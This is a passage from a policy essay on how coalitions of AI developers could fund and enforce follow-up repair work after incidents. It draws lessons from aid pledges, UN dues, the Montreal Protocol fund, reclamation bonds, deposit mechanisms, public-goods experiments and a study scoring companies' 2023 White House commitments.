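Those who report a flaw to Akrites must also submit a patch. The rule makes finders do some of the work they would otherwise leave to maintainers, and AI models have made it easier to follow. It could also discourage some people from reporting flaws they don't know how to fix. Requiring a patch only for Akrites' help, and not for reports made directly to the project, limits that risk.

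Other groups sell repairs or reserve them for members. The security company Chainguard leads Athena, a coalition whose members pool the flaws they have found. Chainguard patches them privately and gives members the repaired software before the flaws become public. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have announced $5 billion and 20,000 engineers for Lightwell, which repairs the software versions that its business customers use. These repairs are club goods, so those who don't pay must wait for them.

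The drawback is that a hospital or small company that isn't a member may run the same software without protection in the meantime. Both groups say they also work with the original projects on repairs, and IBM has offered one of its Lightwell services free to more than 185 universities and 100 non-profit organisations and think tanks. OSERA, a group of banks, goes further by setting how long the work must last. It contracts companies to maintain its patches for 12 or 24 months.

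Most of these schemes are too new to judge. Robinson, who is also Akrites' chief technology officer, said it had received thousands of reports within two months, about 30 per cent of them duplicates. He expected its main platform to open in September. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which has not joined any of the groups, told Infosecurity that promoting a community project is much easier than handling disclosures on this scale.

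Akrites began with seed money from Alpha-Omega, so it will need its members to keep lending engineers and paying fees. Robinson recalled earlier flaws that had frightened the industry, such as Heartbleed and Log4Shell. Each time, he said, people "got together and fixed things — and then moved on".

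## Do commitments made in advance get the later work done?

Commitments made in advance are most likely to get the work done if someone else already holds the money, or if a member that breaks its word loses something it values. Donors promised Haiti billions of dollars after the 2010 earthquake but had paid little more than half by the end of 2012. American coal companies, by contrast, must guarantee the cost of restoring the land before they start digging. Money collected early can still turn out to be too little.

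### How much of the promised money arrived?

Donors first pledge money, then pay it to a government, agency or contractor, which later spends it on the work. In aid reports, "disbursed" usually means that the money has been paid. *Where did the aid money go*, a Christian Science Monitor article on Haiti, warns that disbursed money has not necessarily been spent. The table shows these stages separately.

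| Arrangement | Promise | Paid, and by when | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti donor conference, 2010 | $5.3bn for 2010–12, all voluntary | 56 per cent by the end of 2012 | Less than donors had paid |
| UN peacekeeping, 2025–26 | Compulsory dues | Probably less than 87 per cent | Missions planned to spend 15 per cent less than their budgets allowed |
| Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, 2024–26 | $526m in new contributions | Over nine-tenths, if donors paid as they had in the past | $335m of the Fund's money left over for 2027–29 |
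| G8 Global Partnership, 2002–12 | Up to $20bn | About $20bn by 2012, by the members' own count | About the same, since members mostly counted spending |

The Haiti conference took place in New York on 31 March 2010, 11 weeks after the earthquake. According to the UN's Office of the Special Envoy for Haiti, 55 governments and international bodies pledged about $4.5 billion for programmes in 2010 and 2011, plus almost $1 billion in debt relief. KFF (2011) reported that they had paid $1.28 billion by the end of 2010, or 63.6 per cent of the programme money due that year. By December 2011 they had paid 52.9 per cent of the two-year total.

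Payments then slowed further. CEPR (2012) noted an increase of only $96 million between December and April, the smallest since the envoy's office began tracking. HaitiLibre (2013) reported that donors had paid 56 per cent of the three-year total. Donors therefore paid roughly $1.3 billion in 2010, $1.1 billion in 2011 and $0.6 billion in 2012. They had promised less for 2012, so fading interest explains only part of the decline.

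Only 22 of the 55 donors to Haiti had paid everything they pledged for 2010 and 2011, according to Caribbean Journal's *UN*, but not every late payment was free-riding. Legislatures had to approve some of the money, and the earthquake had killed many of the officials who would have managed it. Many donors also bypassed Haiti's government. HaitiLibre reports that individual countries gave only 2.4 per cent of what they paid as support for the government's budget, so it had little money of its own to use when a donor's project ran late.

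Donors to Gaza were about as slow after the 2014 war. At a conference in Cairo that October, they pledged $3.5 billion for Gaza, to be paid by the end of 2017. *The World Bank Took the Lead on Monitoring the Disbursement of Funding* (Palestinian Economic Bulletin, 2015) reports that 26.8 per cent had arrived by May 2015. The World Bank's *Reconstructing Gaza* puts the share at 40 per cent by March 2016, and a later World Bank update puts it at 46 per cent by July.

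The Gaza pledges covered more than three years, so the 46 per cent figure alone doesn't show that donors defaulted. But The Jakarta Post's *World Bank urges donors to fulfill Gaza pledges* (2016) reports that payments were about $1.3 billion behind the donors' own schedule that April. They had paid $1.4 billion by then, about half of what they had planned. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and other Arab donors had paid only a small part of their pledges. Israel's limits on imports of building materials also meant that contractors couldn't always use the money that arrived.

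### Does a legal duty to pay work better?

UN members are legally required to pay for peacekeeping, and most pay their UN dues. By 30 September 2026, 141 countries had paid their share of the regular budget in full, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). But unpaid peacekeeping dues from all years reached $4.1 billion, up from $3.7 billion a year earlier, and two countries owed about 88 per cent of this.

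Unlike in Haiti, where the failures were spread across many donors, those at the UN are concentrated among a few large ones. The newsletter writer casquebleu reports in *The contingency plan for peacekeeping financing, explained* that the UN expected the United States to leave over half of its 2025–26 dues unpaid. The American share is about 27 per cent, so more than 13 per cent of the year's money would be missing. The UN told its missions to cut spending by 15 per cent.

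UN peacekeeping missions had fewer people as well as less money. UA.News' *Pakistan urges UN not to weaken peacekeeping missions over budget cuts* reports that the UN sent home a quarter of its uniformed peacekeepers. The Security Council had not reduced the missions' tasks.

Countries that send troops bear part of the remaining cost. *UN peace operations gone broke*, from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, explains that when dues don't arrive, the UN delays repaying these countries for their equipment and, in worse cases, for their personnel. In effect, they lend money to the members that have not paid. An AI developer that supplied engineers for a repair and relied on its partners to reimburse it later would risk the same delay.

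The penalty for not paying UN dues is mild. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a country loses its vote in the General Assembly only once its arrears equal its dues for the previous two full years.

Until 2026, one of the UN's rules made the shortage worse. If the UN billed its members $100 million but received, and therefore spent, only $80 million, the rule treated the other $20 million as unspent and required the UN to credit it to members, although the UN had never had the money. Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026) reports that the General Assembly overhauled the rule in June 2026. An AI coalition that promises to refund surplus contributions should refund only what it has received.

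### Why have donors paid into the Multilateral Fund?

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty under which countries phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Since 1991 its Multilateral Fund has paid developing countries for the extra cost of switching to substitutes. IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023) credits the Fund with a large part of the treaty's success. The Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

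The Fund asks for new money every three years. According to the Multilateral Fund's *Replenishment*, a panel of technical experts first estimates what developing countries will need, and the treaty's members then agree on a total. Richer countries divide the contributions by a formula based on the UN scale of assessments, and over the Fund's history they have paid more than nine-tenths of what they owed.

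Recipients also have duties. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025) describes the terms for current work on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that warm the climate. A country must commit to at least a first 10 per cent cut without asking for more money. When it applies for each new instalment, it must report what it did with the previous one and present a plan for the next.

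The Fund may be an unusually favourable case, for several reasons:

- **The bill was modest.** IGSD puts the average before 2024 at about $500 million for each three-year period. UN peacekeeping costs about 30 times as much per year.
- **Large members gained even if they acted alone.** In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), Cass Sunstein cites an American government estimate that cutting these chemicals unilaterally would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of almost $1.4 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer. In the notation of the four-developer example, *v* was greater than *c*.
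- **Staying outside was expensive.** The treaty bans members from trading the controlled chemicals, and some products that contain them, with countries that have not joined. A country that refused to join could lose both suppliers and customers.
- **Donors and recipients would meet again.** A donor that failed to pay would face the others at the next negotiation, and a recipient that did no work could lose its next instalment.

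China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only after the 1990 agreement to create its Multilateral Fund, so the promise of money also brought in countries that the trade ban alone had not. We can't tell from one successful treaty how much the money and the trade ban each contributed.

A high payment rate can also be misleading if donors promised too little. In November 2026, members agreed on $695 million for 2027–29. The Ozone Secretariat calls this support adequate, but allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the experts had estimated a need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. The package therefore covers 41 to 57 per cent of the estimated need, so much of the work may go unfunded even if every donor pays in full.

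Only $360 million of the package is new, and the other $335 million is money the Fund has not yet spent. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* set new contributions for the previous period at $175.2 million a year, or $525.6 million in all, so donors have cut their contributions by almost a third. Slow decisions may be one reason for the unspent money, since UNEP records that the Fund's executive committee began discussing cost rules for HFCs in 2017 and agreed on them only in December 2024.

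Monitoring has been difficult even for this treaty. Scientists have measured more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, in the atmosphere than countries' reports account for. Members discussed building more monitoring stations, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on matters such as how host countries would run them.

### Did the Global Partnership keep its ten-year promise?

In 2002 the G8, a group of seven rich democracies and Russia, promised to raise up to $20 billion over ten years to secure or destroy dangerous weapons and materials, mainly in Russia. The United States was to provide half. By their own count, the members of this Global Partnership had spent about the full amount by 2012, so countries can keep voluntary pledges for a decade.

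Donors had a strong interest in the work because they feared terrorists might steal the weapons. Each could also run its own projects instead of paying into a common fund, which gave it control and something to show its voters. But the American half of the $20 billion largely continued programmes from the 1990s, so much of the money might have arrived without the pledge. An AI developer could similarly promise $50 million for safety and count the salaries of existing staff towards it.

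Spending was slow at first because donors and Russia had to settle who would be liable for accidents and who could enter secret sites. Results differed greatly between tasks. Russia and its partners dismantled most of the retired nuclear submarines within the ten years. Russia did not finish destroying its chemical weapons until 2017, five years after its treaty deadline. A plan to dispose of surplus plutonium made little progress, and Russia suspended it in 2016. A coalition therefore needs to check both whether members provide the money they promised and whether the work gets finished.

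### What happens when the money comes first?

Some laws require companies to guarantee money for later work before they start, so that they cannot choose not to pay once the main business is over. A 1977 American law requires a coal company to post a reclamation bond, a guarantee that it will restore the land, before it can get a mining permit. The bond must be large enough for the regulator to hire someone else to do the work if the company does not. The company can deposit cash or other assets, or pay a surety company to guarantee the amount.

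The regulator can release up to 60 per cent of the bond once the company has refilled and reshaped the land, and more once plants are growing again. It keeps the rest until the restoration has lasted at least five years, or ten in dry regions. A company that stops work early forfeits the remaining money, which the regulator uses to finish the job.

Nuclear operators face a similar problem, since a plant earns nothing while workers take it apart. American operators have to set money aside in trust funds, usually while the plant is still selling electricity. An AI developer could likewise set money aside for a model's follow-up work while customers are using the model, because it may have less income after a serious failure forces it to withdraw the model.

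Evidence is mixed on whether such sums are enough. In 2008 GAO, the congressional auditor, examined guarantees for mines of gold, copper and other hard minerals on federal land in western states. Operators had provided guarantees worth $982 million for 1,463 operations, but the guarantees for 52 operations were too small, by a combined $61 million. Most operations therefore met the requirement, but the requirement was based on cost estimates, which can be wrong.

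The cleanup estimate for the Summitville gold mine in Colorado was far too low. The owner abandoned the mine in 1992, and water polluted with acid and metals threatened the river below. The state held a bond of a few million dollars, but the cleanup has cost more than $150 million, mostly in public money. The bond was for restoring the land, and nobody had set aside enough to treat polluted water for decades.

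Coal regulators have also accepted a promise to pay from companies with strong accounts, with no separate money behind it. This practice, called self-bonding, is least useful when the company fails, which is when the public needs the guarantee. Three of the largest American coal companies (Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody) filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of these promises outstanding. Arch and Peabody later replaced theirs with guarantees from others, but in 2018 GAO advised Congress to consider ending the practice.

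Nuclear funds have also had trouble estimating decommissioning costs. GAO (2012) compared the American regulator's formula with detailed cost estimates for 12 reactors. For five, the formula gave only 57 to 76 per cent of the detailed estimate. In Britain, the National Audit Office reported in 2022 that the expected cost of decommissioning seven advanced gas-cooled power stations had almost doubled since 2004–05, to £23.5 billion. The government had added £5.1 billion to their fund, and the fund had asked for another £5.6 billion.

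These arrangements prevent default much better than they predict costs. Summitville is the closest comparison to a serious AI incident, because an unexpected kind of damage can cost more to repair than any sum based on routine work. A power station's fund also builds up over decades, whereas an AI developer may replace a model within a year.

### How large must a deposit be?

The coal law depends on a regulator that can refuse a permit. In *Providing Public Goods in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (2009), Anke Gerber and Philipp Wichardt propose a mechanism for groups that have no such authority:

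1. Each member pays a deposit before any work begins.
2. If anyone refuses, everyone gets the deposit back and the agreement does not start.
3. If everyone pays, each member gets its deposit back once it has made its agreed contribution.
4. A member that does not contribute loses its deposit.

When members leave a deposit with a neutral holder, nobody has to pursue a defaulter for money afterwards. The deposit only has to exceed what a member could save by defaulting.

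In the four-developer example, each developer can do 10 units of work, a unit costs $1 million, and each unit is worth $0.4 million to every developer. Let *D* be the deposit in millions of dollars, and suppose that the other three developers do all their work. The fourth then has these results:

| What the fourth developer does | Its gain in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| All 10 units | 0.4 × 40 − 10 = 6 |
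| No units, and it loses the deposit | 0.4 × 30 − *D* = 12 − *D* |
| No units, and the deposit buys follow-up work at cost | 0.4 × (30 + *D*) − *D* = 12 − 0.6*D* |

If the holder gives the forfeited money to an unrelated cause, full work is the better choice when 12 − *D* is less than 6, so the deposit must exceed $6 million. If the money buys follow-up work instead, 12 − 0.6*D* must be less than 6, so the deposit must exceed $10 million. The second deposit must be larger because the defaulter benefits from the work its deposit buys, recovering 40 cents of every dollar it forfeits.

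For a member that owes *q* units, the two conditions are

*D > (c − v)q* and *D > cq*.

A deposit that pays for the missing work has to exceed the full cost of that work. If the work costs $10 million and the deposit is exactly $10 million, a defaulter would have paid someone else to do its share, and would gain $6 million whether or not it defaulted. The larger deposit is usually the better choice, because victims need the repair more than they need the defaulter to lose money.

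Paying the deposit is also worthwhile for a developer if the others pay. It gains $6 million by joining, less the cost of having its money tied up, but nothing by refusing, because that stops the agreement. At 10 per cent annual interest, tying up a $10.5 million deposit for a year would cost about $1 million.

The deposit must be larger if the coalition can't reliably detect defaults. If it detects only half of them, a deposit that goes to an unrelated cause must exceed $12 million instead of $6 million. A larger deposit also harms an honest member more if the coalition takes it by mistake.

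In *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (2013), Todd Cherry and David McEvoy found that laboratory groups cooperated more with refundable deposits than without them. This supports using deposits as an incentive, but the experimenters held the money and could see exactly what each player had contributed. An AI coalition would have to agree on who holds the deposits and pay someone to judge whether, for example, a developer had really searched its records for misuse.

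### What might a follow-up clause contain?

The clause below is an illustration, not a tested contract or legal advice. It assumes that the four developers in the example each owe $10 million of work. An assessor, who can be a person or a firm independent of all four, decides what the work is and whether a member has done it.

| Part | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | This clause takes effect when the members begin a joint intervention, or when the assessor finds that a member's AI system has damaged computers that it had no permission to use. |
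| Tasks | Within 14 days, the assessor publishes a list of repairs, monitoring, retesting and compensation, with a cost, a date and a responsible member for each task. Nobody works on an outside owner's system without the owner's consent, and the owner may choose money instead. |
| Named holder | A named bank that no member controls holds the deposits and pays out only on the assessor's written instruction. |
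| Money held in advance | Each member deposits $10.5 million when it signs. The bank returns $1 million for each unit of work that the member completes and the last $0.5 million at the end. |
| Test of completion | A repair is complete when outside testers can no longer reproduce the fault in any listed system. Monitoring is complete when the responsible member has published every monthly report up to the review date and the assessor finds no remaining reason to continue. |
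| Replacement on default | If a member is more than 30 days late, the assessor hires a replacement from an agreed list and uses that member's deposit to pay for the work. If the money runs out, the others advance the rest, up to a third more than their own shares, and may recover it from the defaulter. |

Returning the deposit in steps preserves the developer's incentive to finish the work. A developer that has finished six units has $4.5 million left on deposit and $4 million of work left to do, so it still gains by finishing. If the bank returned half the deposit after the first visible repair, the developer could save money by abandoning the remaining work.

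The assessor's power is the part members are most likely to resist, but without it the clause would have the same weakness as Afghanistan's lead-nation system. Members could limit the power by allowing a quick appeal to an arbitrator while the replacement continues the repair.

### Would demanding terms keep developers out?

Scott Barrett found in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that an agreement no outside party can enforce tends to attract few members when full cooperation would achieve much more than separate action.

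This happens with the four developers. If three of them form a coalition, each does 10 units of work and gains $2 million, while the fourth does nothing and gains $12 million. The fourth would gain only $6 million by joining, so it stays out. None of the three wants to leave, because the remaining two would lose money by continuing alone and would stop. The coalition therefore settles at three members and does 30 of the 40 worthwhile units.

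Gerber and Wichardt's rule that everyone must sign discourages the fourth developer from refusing only if the other three cannot easily replace the rule. If the rule holds, the fourth gets nothing by refusing. But the other three would rather go ahead and gain $2 million each than abandon the work. If the fourth expects them to go ahead, it can refuse and wait for them to sign a new agreement without it.

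The Montreal Protocol addressed this problem by making membership valuable in itself. In the example, the fourth developer would join for a members-only benefit worth more than $6 million. Governments could offer such a benefit by buying AI services only from companies that have signed a follow-up clause, or insurers could charge signatories less. Rival developers who worked together to cut an outsider off from customers would face antitrust risks.

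Members can also ask less of a developer that gains less. Suppose the fourth developer values each unit at only $0.2 million. It would lose $2 million by doing all 10 units, so it would refuse even if its refusal stopped the agreement. If the clause required only five units from it, it would gain $2 million, and the others would gain $4 million each, twice what they would get as a group of three. Uniform terms can therefore leave every member worse off than terms adjusted to each member.

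A coalition may be better off without some companies. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Judson Boomhower, 2019) studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to obtain bonds. About one producer in 20 left the industry soon afterward, and pollution outcomes improved. Those that left were mostly small and more likely to have poor environmental records. But Texas could stop producers without a bond from drilling. A developer that rejects a voluntary coalition's terms can keep selling its models, and the coalition then has less influence over it than before.

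### Can members commit to work they cannot foresee?

An AI developer can't list every fault that its future models may have. A contract that names only certain repairs lets a member refuse any others, but few companies will sign one that requires them to repair "all harm". The illustrative clause avoids both problems by specifying who decides, how quickly and with what money, while leaving the list of tasks until after an incident.

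Deposits made in advance do not guarantee enough money for the later work. The coalition could regularly ask outside experts for a new estimate, as the Multilateral Fund does, but the Fund's donors have just agreed on about half of what their experts recommended. A stronger rule would require each member to top up its deposit within 60 days of a higher estimate. Most companies would insist on a maximum, as the owners of American nuclear reactors have, and the costs of a bad enough incident would exceed it. Only insurance or public money could cover the rest.

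Unforeseen work is therefore a good reason not to treat a deposit as the limit of what a developer owes, but a weaker reason to go without one, because much follow-up work is of a predictable kind, such as preserving records, warning affected people, retesting and paying investigators for the first few months. Even a modest deposit can pay for the start of this work while members negotiate over the rest.

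### Does a funded cleanup encourage carelessness?

If a common fund pays for every cleanup, each member bears only part of the cost of its own mistakes. Suppose a developer can spend $2 million on precautions that reduce the chance of a $40 million cleanup from 20 to 10 per cent. The precautions save $4 million on average, so a developer that pays for its own cleanups will take them. If four developers share the cost of every cleanup equally, the developer's own share of that saving is only $1 million, so it will not take the precautions.

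Many American states run funds that pay to clean up leaks from petrol stations' fuel tanks, and these funds charge careful and careless owners much the same. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White, reports that leaks fell by more than 20 per cent when one state ended its fund and owners had to buy private insurance. Insurers charged more for riskier tanks, which gave owners a reason to replace them.

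Dividing the cost in layers, as the oil and nuclear schemes do, restores much of the incentive. If the developer that caused the damage pays the first $20 million of the $40 million and all four share the remainder equally, it pays $25 million in total. The precautions then save it $2.5 million on average, more than their $2 million cost. Separate deposits for each member support this arrangement better than a single pool, because each member can lose its own money.

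Payments for cleanup can lead companies to produce more waste. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported in *Nature Climate Change* (2015) that Russian chemical plants produced far more HFC-23 and other waste gases once carbon credits made destroying those gases profitable.

The Multilateral Fund limits a similar risk with a cut-off date. According to UNEP, factory capacity is eligible for funding only if it was installed by 1 January 2020 or 1 January 2024, depending on the country, so nobody can build a polluting factory later and have the Fund pay to convert it. An AI coalition could refuse to subsidise repairs to any model that a member released without agreed safeguards after this rule took effect. The coalition's fund would still have to pay outside victims at once and recover the money from the developer, because otherwise the victims would bear the cost of a rule meant to discipline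 the developer.

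## Does public credit lead members to finish the work?

Public credit, the recognition of what a named member has promised or done, can lead people to contribute more. In experiments, however, it has raised promises more reliably than contributions, and publicly identified people still gave less as the rounds went on. Credit is most likely to help a coalition if it goes to finished work that an outsider has checked.

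### How would credit pay for the work?

A developer known for finishing its repairs might win customers who can't judge a model's safety themselves, such as hospitals. It might also recruit engineers more easily, and officials might prefer it for contracts or consult it before they write rules. In the four-developer example, these private benefits would make the work worthwhile if they came to at least $0.6 million per completed unit.

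Credit for an announcement does not change that calculation if the developer keeps the credit whether or not it does the work. Suppose a developer gains $10 million in goodwill by promising to do 10 units, and its three partners do all of theirs. If it keeps its promise, it gains $6 million from the work and $10 million from the announcement, for a total of $16 million. If it does nothing, it gains $12 million from its partners' work and the same $10 million from the announcement, for a total of $22 million. Breaking the promise leaves it $6 million better off, the same amount as without the credit.

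The announcement can still help if a developer loses goodwill by breaking its promise. Losing goodwill worth more than $6 million would be enough, and would work much like forfeiting a deposit. But goodwill is less dependable than a deposit that a bank can hold until the work is done, because the public may forget what the company promised.

Public attention may also fade before the work ends. Suppose credit for a unit is worth $1 million in the first month after an incident and loses a tenth of its value each month. By the sixth month it is worth $0.59 million, slightly less than the developer needs. A developer that does one unit a month would complete five and abandon the other five.

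### Do people give more when others can see them?

In *Public goods experiments without confidentiality*, Andreoni and Petrie (2004) studied 200 students at the University of Wisconsin. They put the students in groups of five and gave each student 20 tokens a round. A token was worth two cents to a student who kept it, or one cent to each of the five members if the student contributed it. Contributors got back half of what they gave, close to the 40 per cent in the four-developer example. Each group played eight rounds before the students changed partners.

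All the students knew the group's total. Some also saw how much each member gave, some saw photographs of the other members, and some saw both.

| What students saw besides the total | Average share of tokens contributed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.3% |
| Each member's contribution | 26.9% |
| Photographs of the members | 39.5% |
| Each member's photograph and contribution | 48.1% |

Neither kind of information had a statistically significant effect alone, but the two together raised contributions by 59 per cent. A coalition should therefore not expect much from public credit if it publishes only a total, or lists its members without saying what each one did.

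Even when students saw both photographs and the amounts contributed, contributions fell from about 55 per cent in the first round to 27 per cent in the eighth. By then, these students gave about as much as those who saw only photographs. This is discouraging for monitoring and upkeep, which require members to contribute repeatedly.

Andreoni and Petrie also tried reporting contributions in two categories, 0–14 tokens and 15–20 tokens. With exact reporting, 12.3 per cent of contributions were exactly 15 tokens, the least that would put a student in the upper category. With category reporting, 31.8 per cent were exactly 15 tokens, but the average contribution hardly changed. If a coalition awards a badge for six months of monitoring, some members may do six months instead of three, while others may do six instead of nine.

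In another version, students could choose to give anonymously. Almost none did, and one explained that other members would assume an anonymous giver had kept the money. An AI developer that keeps a repair secret for security reasons could similarly look like a free-rider.

Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues (2014) worked with a Californian electricity company on a programme to prevent blackouts (*Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment*). Residents who joined let the company install a device that reduces their air conditioning when electricity demand is unusually high. The researchers posted sign-up sheets in shared spaces, usually near the mailboxes. Some sheets asked for a name and unit number, while others asked for a code that neighbours could not recognise.

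Among the 1,408 residents in the main comparison, 3.0 per cent joined when the sheets used codes and 8.8 per cent joined when they used names. The increase was nearly seven times the estimated effect of offering $25. It was concentrated among homeowners, whose rate rose from 2.4 to 9.9 per cent. The rate among renters rose from 4.5 to 5.9 per cent, an increase that was not statistically significant.

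Yoeli and colleagues had expected this difference because renters move more often and have less reason to care what their neighbours think. A developer that doesn't expect to deal with its partners for long may also have less reason to care what they think. The effect was also smaller among another 1,005 residents whose leaflets did not describe the programme as a public good, though the evidence for this difference is weaker.

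The experiment measured how many people signed up. Signing up was most of what this programme needed from residents, because the company operated the device once it was installed. A developer that signs up for a year of monitoring, however, still has nearly all of the work to do.

Public credit may motivate members less when they are also paid. In *Doing Good or Doing Well?*, Ariely, Bracha and Meier (2009) had students earn money for a charity by repeatedly pressing two keyboard keys. Some also earned money for themselves, and some had to tell the others in the room how they had done. Students worked harder when others would learn their results, but payment raised their effort less in public than in private. Ariely and colleagues explain that payment makes it harder for onlookers to tell whether someone is being generous, so the work makes less of a good impression.

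A coalition that reimburses a developer for a repair and praises its generosity might therefore get less than the reimbursement and the praise would achieve separately, added together. The problem may be smaller for companies, since people expect them to seek profit. A hospital choosing a supplier mainly wants to know that the repair works, whoever paid for it.

These experiments show that people respond when others can see what they do, but the effect sizes do not apply to AI developers. The students and residents were deciding only for themselves and risked small sums. A company's managers answer to its owners, and the people who would get the credit may change jobs before the work is finished.

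### Does review raise promises or contributions?

Under "pledge and review", members choose their own pledges, which the other members then judge. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change uses a version of this. In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested the method with 195 German university students in groups of five.

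Each student had five chips worth €0.10 and 15 worth €1. Every contributed chip, whatever its value, returned €0.05 to each member of the group. The group also risked a disaster that would cost each member €20. The disaster was certain if the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, and its probability fell steadily to zero as contributions rose from 50 to 100. The group therefore did best if everyone contributed everything, but each student did best by contributing nothing.

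Each group first chose a target. Its members then made non-binding pledges and contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions, they also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). They did this after the pledges, between the two stages or at the end, depending on the version. The grades did not affect anyone's pay.

Groups set significantly higher targets when members graded one another after the pledges or at the end. Members also pledged more in all three versions with grading, although some of the statistical evidence for this is weak.

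**Contributions did not rise significantly in any version of the experiment.** The largest increase was 19 per cent (p = 0.112), when members graded one another at the end. The average risk of disaster was 62 per cent in this version and 84 per cent without review, so the effect was important if it was real. Each version had only nine or ten groups, which may have been too few to detect a moderate effect.

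On average, students in every version pledged less than the target required and gave less than they had pledged. A coalition that used pledges to measure its review work would therefore have overestimated how much it had done.

When students could see only pledges, those who pledged more got better grades. Halfway through, grades depended on what students had given, not on what they had pledged. At the end, a student who had pledged more got a worse grade than one who had given the same amount but pledged less. Holding the review after the work is due would therefore remove much of the reward for an empty promise.

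Review also did little about the students who gave least. Barrett and Dannenberg counted anyone who gave five or fewer chips in the first stage as a free-rider. Groups that avoided disaster at least half the time averaged 0.09 free-riders, compared with 1.66 in groups for which disaster was certain. The free-riders led others to cut their contributions in the second stage. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review does harm but recommend combining it with measures that change what free-riders stand to gain.

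### Can credit draw effort away from hidden work?

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) why rewarding one task can harm work on another. People have limited time, so when an employer pays more for a task that can be measured, employees shift effort to that task from those that can't. A school that pays teachers for their pupils' test scores may get better scores but less teaching of whatever the tests leave out. If the unmeasured task matters enough, a fixed salary can work better than a bonus.

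Finding flaws is easier to publicise than repairing them. A discovery has a date and a number, and sometimes a frightening story. When maintenance goes well, there are no incidents, so few people notice it. Even Project Glasswing's detailed counts did not include how many users had installed the patches.

Suppose a developer has 10 security engineers, and each can either find four flaws a month or repair four. With five engineers on each task, the team finds 20 flaws a month and repairs all 20. A newspaper then starts ranking developers by how many flaws they find, so the developer moves three engineers from repair to discovery. The team now finds 32 flaws a month and repairs eight. The developer's ranking improves, but the number of unrepaired flaws grows by 24 a month.

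If the newspaper ranked developers by completed repairs instead, the developer would do best to go back to five engineers on each task, because it can't repair flaws that nobody has found. Counting the last step therefore also rewards the earlier ones. The developer might still choose the 20 easiest repairs, so the count should give more weight to serious flaws, and someone other than the developer should judge how serious each flaw is.

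Some tasks, such as monitoring, have no final step to count. A monitoring team that finds no misuse may have done excellent work or none at all. Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving tasks that are easy to measure and tasks that are hard to measure to different people. A coalition could let its members compete for credit for repairs, but give monitoring to a separate team with a fixed budget, regardless of how many incidents it reports.

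### How did companies score on their 2023 promises?

Sixteen companies, most of them in 2023, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored how well each company kept them. They turned the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on about 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

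The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 per cent, though Apple signed only in July 2024 and had less time to publish evidence. The table shows the strongest commitment and the two weakest.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and sound | 92.2% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses | 34.4% |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 22.9% |

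Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model. The paper's summary gives 17 per cent for this commitment instead of 22.9 per cent. The difference matches the effect of a single company's score, Palantir's, which is zero in one part of the paper and full marks in another.

The high score for marking images and sound is misleading because half of the companies made no models that produce either and received the points automatically. A company could therefore get credit in a public ranking for keeping a promise that required no action.

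All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues think market forces clearly encourage companies to describe capabilities, since these descriptions also help sell the product. The contrast fits Holmström and Milgrom's theory, but companies may also have held back evaluations to protect sensitive details.

A company with a low score may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company may protect its model weights well but keep its methods secret so that they don't help potential thieves. The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation.

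The study also cannot show whether being scored changes what companies do. It gives only one set of scores, with no earlier scores or similar unscored companies for comparison. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4 per cent and the other companies 40.7 per cent, but the Forum's members may have been more careful before they joined, and more of the commitments applied to their work. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment, for instance after six months, partly to clarify whether they did anything they would not have done anyway.

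None of the 30 indicators covers work after an incident. Two measure whether a company rewards people who report weaknesses, but none measures whether it repairs them, so a company could get a perfect score without repairing any. Wang and colleagues also recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them. For a repair, that evidence could be a public test result.

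### What should earn credit, and who should certify it?

A coalition can give members credit for announcing follow-up work, paying for it or completing it. Some of these kinds of credit are easier than others to earn while the work is unfinished.

| Credit for | When it comes | How the work could remain undone | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcing | At once, when public attention is greatest | The member does nothing more | Anyone who can read the promise |
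| Paying | When the money arrives | The money is too little, or nobody spends it well | The fund or bank that receives it |
| Completing | At the end, when few may be watching | The member chose an easy task or the test was weak | An independent tester, or the people the work was for |

Credit for paying is still useful because some members have money but not the right engineers, and a bank can easily confirm a payment. Donated computing credits should earn recognition only for the part the coalition could use.

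Who should certify completion depends on the task. Outside testers can certify a repair, the owner of a damaged system can confirm that it works again, and victims can confirm that they have received compensation. A certificate for monitoring should cover a stated period and then expire.

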